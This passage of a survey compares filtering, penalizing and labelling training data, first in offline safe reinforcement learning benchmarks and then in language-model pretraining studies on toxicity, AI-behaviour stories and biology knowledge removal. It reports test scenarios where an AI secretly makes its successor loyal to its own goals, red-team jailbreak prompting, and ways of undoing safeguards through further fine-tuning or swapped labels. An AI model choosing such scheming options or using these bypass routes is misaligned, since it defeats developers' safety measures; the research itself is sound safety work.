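The paper's main text has a shorter table of 23 representative tasks, and its averages differ from those in the full table. In Safety Gymnasium, the short table's average reward and cost are 0.34 and 2.30 for BC-All, 0.27 and 0.60 for BC-Safe, 0.41 and 2.88 for BCQ-Lag, and 0.36 and 3.15 for CPQ. The choice of tasks matters most in MetaDrive, where BC-Safe's average cost is 1.2 in the short table, over the limit, and 0.58 in the full one. The short table includes only three driving tasks, and BC-Safe's cost is 3.25 on one of them, hard roads with sparse traffic. Its cost never exceeds 0.40 on the other eight driving tasks in the full table.

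Filtering reduces reward in some tasks but not in others. In one task, a four-legged robot earns reward by running but must keep to a speed limit. BC-All and BC-Safe both score 0.98 for reward, while filtering cuts the cost from 3.72 to 0.29. In a driving task on medium roads with sparse traffic, filtering cuts the cost from 3.34 to 0.30 but also cuts the reward from 0.83 to 0.33.

The penalizing methods are sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious. CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, incurs 12.5 times the cost limit on one button-pressing task. In MetaDrive it incurs almost no cost, but its average reward is lower than that of the least rewarding recorded drive. BCQ-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to a method that stays near the data, gets slightly more reward than the best recorded run on a two-legged running task, but incurs 18 times the permitted cost. Liu and colleagues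 attribute these failures to errors in estimating cost, which BC-Safe does not need to do.

BC-Safe still exceeds the limit on seven tasks. Its worst result is 3.38, for a car circling inside a boundary in Safety Gymnasium. It scores 0.84 on an almost identical task in Bullet Safety Gym. Liu and colleagues point out that Safety Gymnasium episodes are longer and divided into shorter steps, which may make training harder. Longer episodes also give small imitation errors more time to compound.

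Luck also affects which runs the filter keeps. In the goal, button and pushing tasks of Safety Gymnasium, each episode starts from a random layout, and some layouts give the robot a clear path to its goal. A run can earn high reward with zero cost because its layout was easy. Filtering favours such runs, so the training data contains fewer examples of difficult layouts.

### Less data and false labels

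Most methods incurred lower costs when trained on larger datasets. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while the Constrained Decision Transformer performed well even with little.

They also tested mislabelled outliers by changing the recorded totals of up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories to a cost below the threshold and a high reward. CPQ deteriorated sharply in Safety Gymnasium, earning less reward and incurring more cost. Filtering is vulnerable to the same error, because a dangerous trajectory with a falsely low cost passes BC-Safe's filter.

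Another test removed the high-reward trajectories from either the low-cost or the high-cost half of the data. The methods generally learned riskier behaviour in Bullet Safety Gym when these trajectories were removed from the low-cost half, and tended to become safer when they were removed from the high-cost half. The second change is a partial filter, and it helped methods that already penalized cost.

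### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trains on all the data and penalizes none of it. It is a sequence model, built like a small language model. It predicts the next action from the recent situations and actions and two targets: the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. If a developer asks for a total reward of 80 and a total cost of 10, and the first step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the targets for the next step are 79 and 9.

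During training, the targets are the totals that each recorded trajectory went on to reach, so the model learns from a reckless run what to do when the cost target is high. This is a form of *conditional training*, in which a model learns from labelled good and bad examples and the developer asks for the good kind when using it.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. If the best recorded run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70, a model asked for 80 must miss one of the targets. Liu and colleagues added copies of the best safe runs, labelled with impossible reward targets, to teach the model to give up reward before exceeding the cost target. On five Bullet tasks with a threshold of 10, leaving out these copies raised the average cost from 0.72 to 1.54. Adding a cost target to an ordinary Decision Transformer, without the other changes, gave a cost of 4.42.

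The same paper compared CDT with clones of differently chosen parts of the data. The table converts its rewards to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Training data | Reward | Cost | Tasks within limit, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 0.79 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Only those within the limit (BC-Safe) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 5 |
| Only high-cost trajectories | 0.85 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Only those with costs near the limit | 0.79 | 1.14 | 3 |
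| Only those with nearly the best reward for their cost | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0 |
| All trajectories, with targets (CDT) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5 |

Choosing examples by reward alone gave the highest score but more than twice the permitted safety cost. Cloning the whole dataset was surprisingly safe on the car-circling task, where it had a lower cost than BC-Safe (0.62 against 0.74) and earned slightly more reward. A cloned policy can stay within the cost limit even if some trajectories in the data exceed it, as long as enough of the others are well below it.

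More than half of CDT's 0.12 average advantage over BC-Safe comes from one task, in which a drone has to fly fast between two boundaries. CDT scores 0.64 on that task and BC-Safe scores 0.33.

Liu and colleagues used the same drone task to test the effect of mislabelled trajectories, falsifying the labels of up to 2% of the high-cost ones. The first of two safeguards linked each impossible target to a varying choice of good trajectories, so that a single false one had less influence. The cost averaged 0.61, close to the 0.58 without false labels. The second safeguard discarded trajectories with unusual combinations of reward and cost. Its cost averaged 0.76, but it failed when 2% were falsified, with a cost of 1.32.

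CDT does less well across the whole benchmark, staying within the limit on only 21 of the 38 tasks. Its average cost is slightly too high in two of the simulators. Liu and colleagues note that it performs poorly on complex tasks in highly random environments. One would expect this if low-cost examples succeed partly by luck.

Its average driving reward of 0.42 is also misleading, because two of the nine policies score 0.87 and 0.88 while exceeding the cost limit. The other seven average 0.29, which is still about twice BC-Safe's average on the same seven tasks.

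### Methods from late 2024 to 2026

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, combine selection with a penalty. Their method, TraC, first clones the whole dataset to obtain a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then marks the most rewarding safe trajectories as desirable. Every unsafe trajectory counts as undesirable, as do the least rewarding safe ones. The score of a trajectory is

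$$\psi(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Training increases $\log \sigma(\psi)$ for desirable trajectories and $\log(1 - \sigma(\psi))$ for undesirable ones, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The size of the update against an undesirable trajectory is proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, which is 0.5 when the policy matches the reference and less than 0.01 when $\psi = -5$. The updates therefore shrink once the policy has become unlikely to repeat the behaviour, which avoids the runaway updates that can occur when training simply subtracts the log-probability of a bad example.

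Gong and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method, separately and together, on three tasks. Training only on desirable trajectories gave high rewards at fairly low cost. Training only against undesirable ones gave very low rewards and sometimes high costs, since the policy had no examples of what to do instead. Using both worked best. Without the initial clone, average reward in Bullet Safety Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

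Filtering alone can do even better on the benchmark averages. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the same filter as BC-Safe and then train a transformer similar to CDT. They argue that CDT has too few examples with a cost close to the threshold, which is the target it receives in use. Their solution is to relabel every safe trajectory as if it had been given the full allowance:

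$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big),$$

where $\hat{C}_t$ is the cost still to come at step $t$. With $\kappa = 10$, a drive with a total cost of 4 now starts with an allowance of 10 and finishes with 6 unspent. Its actions stay the same, but it becomes an example of how to behave with a limit of 10.

The resulting policies stay within the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. All three failures are on circling tasks, where the recordings with the highest rewards also tend to have high costs. The next table shows each method's gain in average reward over BC-Safe, followed by its cost.

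| Method | What it does with unsafe trajectories | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Learns from them, with their costs as labels | +0.20 / 1.06 | +0.16 / 1.04 | +0.24 / 0.80 |
| TraC | Clones them at first, then penalizes them | +0.06 / 0.92 | +0.09 / 0.52 | +0.35 / 0.55 |
| Boundary-to-Region | Filters them out | +0.08 / 0.73 | +0.10 / 0.50 | +0.54 / 0.62 |

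TraC's result in MetaDrive is uncertain. The table uses the figures from Gong and colleagues, a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55, but Su and colleagues list a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for the same method. By Su and colleagues' figures, TraC's gain over BC-Safe is 0.17.

At each threshold, Boundary-to-Region learns from the same trajectories as BC-Safe, but its reward in MetaDrive is four times as high. On medium roads with sparse traffic, Boundary-to-Region's reward is 0.92 and BC-Safe's is 0.33, and both stay within the limit. The gap could come from Boundary-to-Region's reward target, which BC-Safe lacks, its more powerful sequence model, or both. Unsafe examples can't explain it, because neither method trains on any. The relabelling doesn't explain it either, since removing it left rewards unchanged and mainly raised costs.

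Without the filter, safety violations rose markedly and results varied more between random seeds, although rewards improved slightly on some tasks. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough good, safe trajectories and may perform worse when these are very rare.

Provably Lifetime Safe reinforcement learning (PLS), the method from Wachi and colleagues mentioned earlier, makes CDT safer without filtering or adding a cost penalty. It adjusts the trained policy's reward and cost targets through careful trials. A statistical model predicts the actual reward and cost for each pair of targets, with a range of uncertainty. The next trial uses only targets whose predicted cost is below the limit even at the pessimistic end of that range.

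PLS was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit on all nine robot tasks, which were tested with a threshold of 20. CDT failed on two tasks, with costs of 2.23 and 1.12. PLS reduced these to 0.77 and 0.90 with only a small loss of reward. The six other methods did not include BC-Safe, so the results do not compare it directly with PLS. PLS needs trials in the real environment, and the researchers accept that a few of these could be unsafe.

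Su and colleagues describe another approach, OASIS, which reshapes the dataset with a diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing noise. Like filtering, OASIS changes the data before the policy is trained, but it can also add new examples. Su and colleagues did not test OASIS, so they have no results comparing it with BC-Safe.

*DexDICE* (November 2026) reduces the amount of labelling needed. It learns from ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones and the full unlabelled dataset. The policy can seek high reward within the region that the safe examples cover, without having to match how often each safe action occurs. On a revised version of the DSRL data, it stays within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks and achieves the highest reward among safe methods on 19. BC-Safe also stays within the limit on 31 tasks on the original data, but under different training conditions.

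*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a filtering method that learns from comparisons between trajectories which ones to keep. When the evidence is too weak to certify a selection, the method uses a conservative one and reports that it could not give a guarantee. The experiments compare it with BC-Safe on 15 DSRL tasks, and also with random selections of the same size, because filtering changes the amount of data as well as its safety.

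The latest methods are hard to rank, even on tasks with the same names, because papers use different cost thresholds. Hu and colleagues use a threshold of 10 on every task for their penalized transformer, while *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) follows the original practice of averaging over three thresholds. A normalized cost of 0.8 can therefore describe quite different behaviour in the two papers.

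### What an exact simulator leaves out

The simulator records a cost at every step and correctly detects whether a robot crossed a line. DSRL therefore compares methods that are given correct costs, except in the tests with false labels. The scores do not reflect the effort of judging whether real driving is safe or the harm that wrong judgements can cause.

Even when its score is correct, a policy can meet the strictest cost limit and still crash occasionally. DSRL limits only the average cost per episode, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out, and in MetaDrive a crash counts towards the same total as speeding.

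The datasets are also unusually convenient for filtering because their creators deliberately collected behaviour at many levels of cost and then thinned out the most common kinds. Other data may lack this range, with almost no crashes in an ordinary traffic log or few safe trajectories in a log from a poor controller. Liu and colleagues themselves called for more diverse and preferably real-world data, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* includes a real-world dataset alongside the simulated ones.

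Finally, the simulated policies receive only 7 to 261 numbers describing each situation, and most of the networks in the original comparison have two hidden layers of 256 units. They therefore have little opportunity to learn the general knowledge that a large language model might gain from an abusive post. DSRL can show whether a controller needs unsafe examples to drive well, but not whether such examples help a model understand harm.

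## Filtering, penalizing and labelling compared on the same text

Language models can learn more from unsafe examples than DSRL's small controllers could, so they may also lose more when bad text is deleted. Korbak and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models from scratch on the same text with different objectives. Filtering and penalizing both reduced unwanted output, but each did badly on at least one measure. A third method, which keeps the bad text and labels it, was usually the best compromise. Larger experiments in 2026 added text that shows good behaviour, and in one of them adding it worked much better than filtering.

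### The objectives side by side

All the models used the design of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, very few by current standards. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the official style guide for the programming language Python. The first two used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files.

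Software scored every sentence or line of code. For toxicity it was the classifier Detoxify, and for the other tasks it was a program that counted personal details or style violations per character. Let $x_i$ be sentence $i$ of a document, $r_i$ its score (higher is better), $\ell_i$ its log-probability given the sentences before it, and $t$ a cutoff. Four of the objectives that training maximizes are then:

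$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{filtering:} \quad & \textstyle\sum_i \ell_i \ \text{ if the average } r_i \text{ exceeds } t, \text{ otherwise } 0 \\
\text{unlikelihood training:} \quad & \textstyle\sum_{i:\, r_i > t} \ell_i \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\, r_i \le t} \sum_j \log(1 - p_{ij}) \\
\text{reward-weighted regression:} \quad & \textstyle\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}\, \ell_i \\
\text{conditional training:} \quad & \log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots)
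\end{aligned}
$$

Filtering keeps or drops whole documents, and the model trains on the remaining ones several times to use the same training budget. An abusive sentence in a long, otherwise polite document can pass the filter, and the model then learns to write it. The other three methods treat each sentence separately.

The penalizing method is unlikelihood training, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ of a bad sentence and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the objective, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes only −0.01. Making an unlikely token even less likely therefore improves the objective very little, whereas it would keep improving the objective if the log-probability were subtracted directly. But the penalty applies to every token of a bad sentence, including ordinary words that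 the model needs elsewhere.

Reward-weighted regression is a soft filter that gives low-scoring sentences less weight. For toxicity, the scores run from −1 to 0 and the researchers set $\beta$ to 1, so a sentence that is certainly toxic still gets 37% of the weight of a clean one. They also tried a variant that compares each score with a learned prediction of that score.

In conditional training, the developer puts a label $c_i$, "good" or "bad", before each sentence and trains the model to predict everything in the ordinary way. To use the model, the developer starts the text with the good label.

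### What the 2023 experiment found

The researchers sampled 4,096 passages from each model and scored them with the same software that had scored the training text, so this comparison can't be used to detect the software's mistakes. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about thirteen times lower. Filtering was best on code style and best or second best on the other two tasks. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a great deal but reduced personal information and style violations only slightly. The tuned value of $\alpha$ was 0.01 for code and 1 for the other tasks, so the penalty on code was very weak. The two reweighting methods improved little on ordinary training, perhaps because bad sentences kept much of their weight.

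The main measure of capability was how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, or by Codex, a related model for programming. By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. On toxicity, conditional training was the best of the new objectives for both safety and capability. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both.

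However, the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, with no constraints on what they write. The ranking was different on a test of writing working code. When models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only new objective to match ordinary training, and unlikelihood training did worst. So filtering lost the most capability on code by the first measure but the least on this test, which is closer to what a programmer wants. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training, while the model penalized for toxicity did very badly.

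The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of keeping bad text. Labels worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents, but the filter removed only whole documents. Some of labelling's advantage may therefore come from working on smaller pieces of text, and a sentence-level filter might have narrowed the gap.

In the next test, another language model wrote adversarial prompts meant to provoke bad output. The researchers scored the responses and used the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. This may be because toxic sentences share a vocabulary that a model can learn to avoid, whereas phone numbers consist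 of digits that it needs for other purposes, but the experiment didn't test this.

The most effective single prompt for eliciting toxicity produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the labelled one and 0.008 from the penalized one. On personal information, the labelled model was safer on average but not in its worst case. A list of made-up email addresses produced a score of 0.058, higher than the 0.036 from the ordinary model's worst prompt. For every method, scores were still rising after ten rounds.

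Labels also worked better when training included them from the start. On personal information, where a lower score is better, full conditional training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added only for the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. The last figure slightly understates how well late labelling can work, because introducing the labels disrupted the model for about 100 million tokens and that run had only about 330 million left. Even so, the fully labelled model took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to become as bad as a late-labelled model was after one.

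### Labelling as a third route

With enough data and a flexible enough model, asking for the good label would produce the same text as cloning only the good sentences. Unlike a model trained on filtered text, a labelled model has also learned from the bad text and relies on the label to avoid producing it. The Constrained Decision Transformer applies the same idea to robots, using a number instead of two labels.

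A drawback of labelling is that the developer has to supply the label every time. Korbak and colleagues put the good label before each adversarial prompt. In the toxicity and personal information tests, they also set the probability of either label to zero, because the model had learned to predict labels and might otherwise have written "bad" and continued with text to match. For code, they blocked only the bad label, let the model write "good" before each line, and deleted these labels afterwards.

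If the label is missing, nothing in the objective favours good text, so a model that has learned the data perfectly would write good and bad sentences in their original proportions, as it would with behaviour cloning. The researchers left 1% of sentences unlabelled so that the model would also learn to predict text without labels. This slightly improved its predictions and had a negligible effect on safety, but the unlabelled sentences included both good and bad text, so training on them doesn't give the model a safe default.

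Someone who controls the whole input can also prompt a labelled model with the bad label, whereas a filtered model has no such label to use. Wang and colleagues object that labelling teaches a model to produce harmful text and only then suppresses it, which is a particular weakness when the model's weights are public and an attacker can work out how the labels function.

Labels can reduce toxic output even if they don't describe harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* put each document's source before its text during training. Starting a prompt with English Wikipedia's address then made the model's output less toxic. This also worked on a model trained without source labels, though less well, presumably because web text already contains some clues about where it comes from.

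Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, as a case where labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results for toxicity. SafeLM, a more recent family of models, uses a tag for harmful text along with several other measures.

### What a penalty does to harmless text

Wang and colleagues compared leaving out, masking and penalizing the same toxic sentences during training. They repeated the last four billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters that had been trained on carefully filtered text, but replaced some documents with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. Only 34 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens were in sentences that a classifier rated as definitely toxic. Another 81 million were possibly toxic and the rest were harmless.

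*Masking* is a form of filtering in which the toxic sentences stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. It is still trained to predict the harmless sentences that follow, so it can learn from the toxic ones as context.

The researchers then measured how well each model predicted new, harmless Reddit posts. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

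| Treatment of the toxic sentences | Perplexity on harmless Reddit posts |
|---|---|
| No Reddit text at all | 18.78 |
| Left out | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | 17.41 |
| Masked | 17.14 |
| Penalized with unlikelihood training | 17.91 |

The penalty removed almost half of the improvement the model could have gained from the harmless Reddit text. It seems to have made the model less likely to write like Reddit in general, even without toxic content. The methods hardly differed on the original training mixture, so the damage was confined to text that resembled the penalized posts. The researchers had already limited the penalty to definitely toxic sentences, because including the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

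A second experiment taught the model facts about invented authors while discouraging it from writing their names, which stood in for copyrighted text. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% of answers contained a name. Masking the names, so that the model was no longer trained to write them, reduced this to 4.1%, and penalizing them reduced it to 1.5%. The share of fully correct answers was 28.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20.8% with masking and 22.3% with the penalty. Masking therefore accounted for most of the reduction in names, and the penalty added only a little.

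A penalty can add much more when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models with 113 million to about one billion parameters on the rest. In a second version, they interrupted training every 50 steps to lower the probability of text from the most medical of the removed documents.

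To predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, the model with the penalty needed more further medical training than the model with filtering alone, about 20 times as much at the largest model size and three times as much at the smallest. But even the model with the penalty needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining.

The penalty was direct and had no lower limit, but it harmed the model's predictions of general text only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between penalties keeps supporting useful predictions. They also tested six gentler or more specific penalties, including one that stopped once a token was unlikely enough, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

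At the smallest model size, the penalty also helped without the filter, but combining the two gave a much better balance. Without the filter, ordinary training teaches the model medicine while the penalty works against it, and a larger model may have room to retain the knowledge anyway. The two methods can therefore work together, with the filter removing medical text and the penalty making medicine harder to learn later.

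### Removing bad stories about AI or adding good ones

Models also learn from their training text how an AI system is supposed to behave, and much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing this material with adding text about well-behaved AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, was trained on 550 billion tokens and cost about $35,000 to train.

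The filter used a list of words and phrases. It removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that contained both a word like "robot" and one like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

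The added text made up about 1% of the training data. Language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions. These documents, which included news articles and science fiction, described an AI in a similar situation choosing the good option. In a separate set, the AI chose the bad option. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents, to test whether any effect carried over to them.

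Each question offers two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the bad option. The last column covers the questions with matching documents. For those results, every model had the same post-training and was told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

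| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices by about four fifths, while filtering reduced them by less than a third on the same questions. With the good examples included, filtering made only a small further difference, most of which disappeared in post-training. Even adding the good examples only in a final one billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic, lowered the rate of bad choices before post-training to 1%.

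The comparison favours adding text in one respect, because the added documents described situations very similar to those in the test. The questions without matching documents came from different sources but covered the same kinds of danger. Adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, had a much weaker effect.

The filter was also too crude to show what a precise filter would achieve, because it removed neutral and technical writing about AI along with the alarming stories. The filtered model may have learned little about how an AI system should act. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random than the unfiltered model's.

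The strangest result is in the third row, where extra stories about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But a model trained on the same kind of stories only near the end of pretraining still chose the bad option 42% of the time after post-training, so timing matters. With only one training run per condition, it's hard to know how far to trust such a reversal.

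The study doesn't include a penalty, so it can't show whether penalizing works better than adding good examples. The good documents contain elements of both, since they often show the AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it rejects it. The improvement also didn't protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models gave disturbing answers on unrelated subjects.

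### Keeping harmful documents and commenting on them

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) combined harmful text and good examples in the same document. The study trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, 5.5% of which a classifier marked as harmful. The filtered version masked every token of the harmful documents, which has the same effect as deleting them but keeps the other text in the same order.

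The annotated version kept the harmful documents and inserted into each a short first-person comment that judged the text so far against a written set of values. An equal amount of harmless text also got comments. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text. A special marker came before each comment, and the same marker introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

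All the models then received the same post-training. The annotated model resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) better than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. It also followed the written values more closely. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Between two smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 2 points. Experiments as small as those of 2023 could easily miss an effect like this.

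Further tests on the smaller models suggest that the harmful text itself contributed. When the researchers trained a model on the comments but masked the documents around them, it followed the written values hardly any better than a model trained without comments. Masking had worked well for Wang and colleagues, but they were trying to prevent toxic output, not teach a model what to value.

The marker had the same weakness as a label. When Minder and colleagues replaced it with the plain word "assistant" at inference time, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the annotated ones lost the most resistance. Their choices in the moral dilemmas barely changed.

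## Removing dangerous knowledge from language models

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured what models tend to write or choose. Filtering has a stronger record at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A model that never learned a subject is hard to trick into explaining it, and anyone who wants its help has to teach it first. Suppressing the knowledge after pretraining leaves much of it in the weights, and a little further training can restore it. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and teaching it the missing subject can take few resources.

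### Knowledge and propensity

A model's *knowledge* is what it can state or do. Its propensity, as defined earlier, is what it tends to do when it can. A model can have either without the other. It may be able to recite a dangerous recipe but refuse, or it may agree to help and then get every step wrong.

Some harms depend on both a model's knowledge and its propensity to misuse it. To write a convincing fraudulent message in a bank's name, a model has to know how banks write to their customers and how to make a reader hurry, and it has to go along with the deception. This knowledge comes from advertisements, novels, business letters and even warnings about fraud, so no filter could remove it and leave a model that writes well. The fraudster can put specific facts, such as the victim's name and bank, in the prompt. A developer who wants to prevent fraud therefore has to reduce the model's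 propensity to assist with it or monitor how people use the model.

Filtering is less clearly suited to hacking. A filter could find some of the specialist texts, but a programmer looking for a flaw to fix needs much the same skills as one who means to exploit it. Filtering is harder when an ability is spread widely through the training text, so a fact that appears in a few thousand scientific papers is much easier to remove than a skill that much of the web helps to teach.

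### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of filtering training data to remove knowledge. They tried to keep models from learning harmless biology that serves as a stand-in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for specialist terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from one of the groups behind the study, says the list has about 6,000 terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and pass immediately. The rest go to a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 examples. These included papers labelled by experts and versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, since dangerous information doesn't always appear in scientific prose.

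The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the standard two-stage version, the classifier rejects any document it gives more than about a 1% chance of being on the forbidden subject. Building and running both stages used less than 1% of the computing needed to train one model.

The *strong filter* removes every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. The *weak filter* is identical in the main part but uses the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers replaced those documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had passed, so that the model still trained on a similar amount of science.

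All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Only the data differed, so differences in the results come from the filtering.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. A known weakness is that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%, so they also made two stricter tests. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. The last two columns of the table show general knowledge, first as the score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and then as the average score on four general tests, including MMLU.

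| Training text | Stricter multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that may come from general tricks for answering such questions, but the result is still weaker than the phrase "deep ignorance" suggests. The unfiltered model was no expert either, since the researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the full set of questions. They also tested factual recall, which is a small part of what making a weapon would require.

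### Further training on the removed subject

*Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. It matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't recall them.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a form of penalizing that was one of the strongest earlier ways to suppress knowledge after pretraining. The developer shows the model text on the dangerous subject and adjusts the model until that text no longer produces the same internal activity as before, while harmless text still does. Before any tampering, the two approaches did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple choice and filtering slightly ahead when models rated answers separately.

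The researchers then trained each model further on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a hard test of the defence because the training material included the kind of papers that experts had used to write the test questions. The filtered models improved but still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before any extra training. The suppressed model returned to roughly that model's original score after a little training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

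Suppression also failed without a deliberate attack. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the model with circuit breaking recovered much of its dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

In absolute terms, though, the attack was small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. They treat this as the price of reversing the filter, but the filtered models were still behind when the run ended, so a full recovery would have cost more.

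Finding the right data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the datasets and questions for the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. No one knows how much that would slow an attacker. EleutherAI claims only that filtering is tamper-*resistant*, and hopes this is enough against people with little data.

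### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. A search tool could give a filtered model the same kind of information.

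Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also protected better against prompts with worked examples and direct interference with the model's internal activity, which had been surprisingly effective against filtering alone on the multiple-choice test.

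No combination of defences withstood further training and information in the prompt together, presumably because further training removes the suppression and the prompt then supplies the facts that the filter kept out.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. That argument fits a chatbot that answers single questions, but it is much weaker for an agent that can search for hours, compare what it finds and carry out the next steps, because such an agent saves its user work even if every document it reads is public.

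### Why suppressed behaviour returns

Preference training and most other fine-tuning adjust a model until its outputs look right, which can take only a small internal change. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay much as they were. Training on a related task then revives the ability with few examples. Tice and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ji and colleagues, called *alignment elasticity*, that language models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining when developers train them further.

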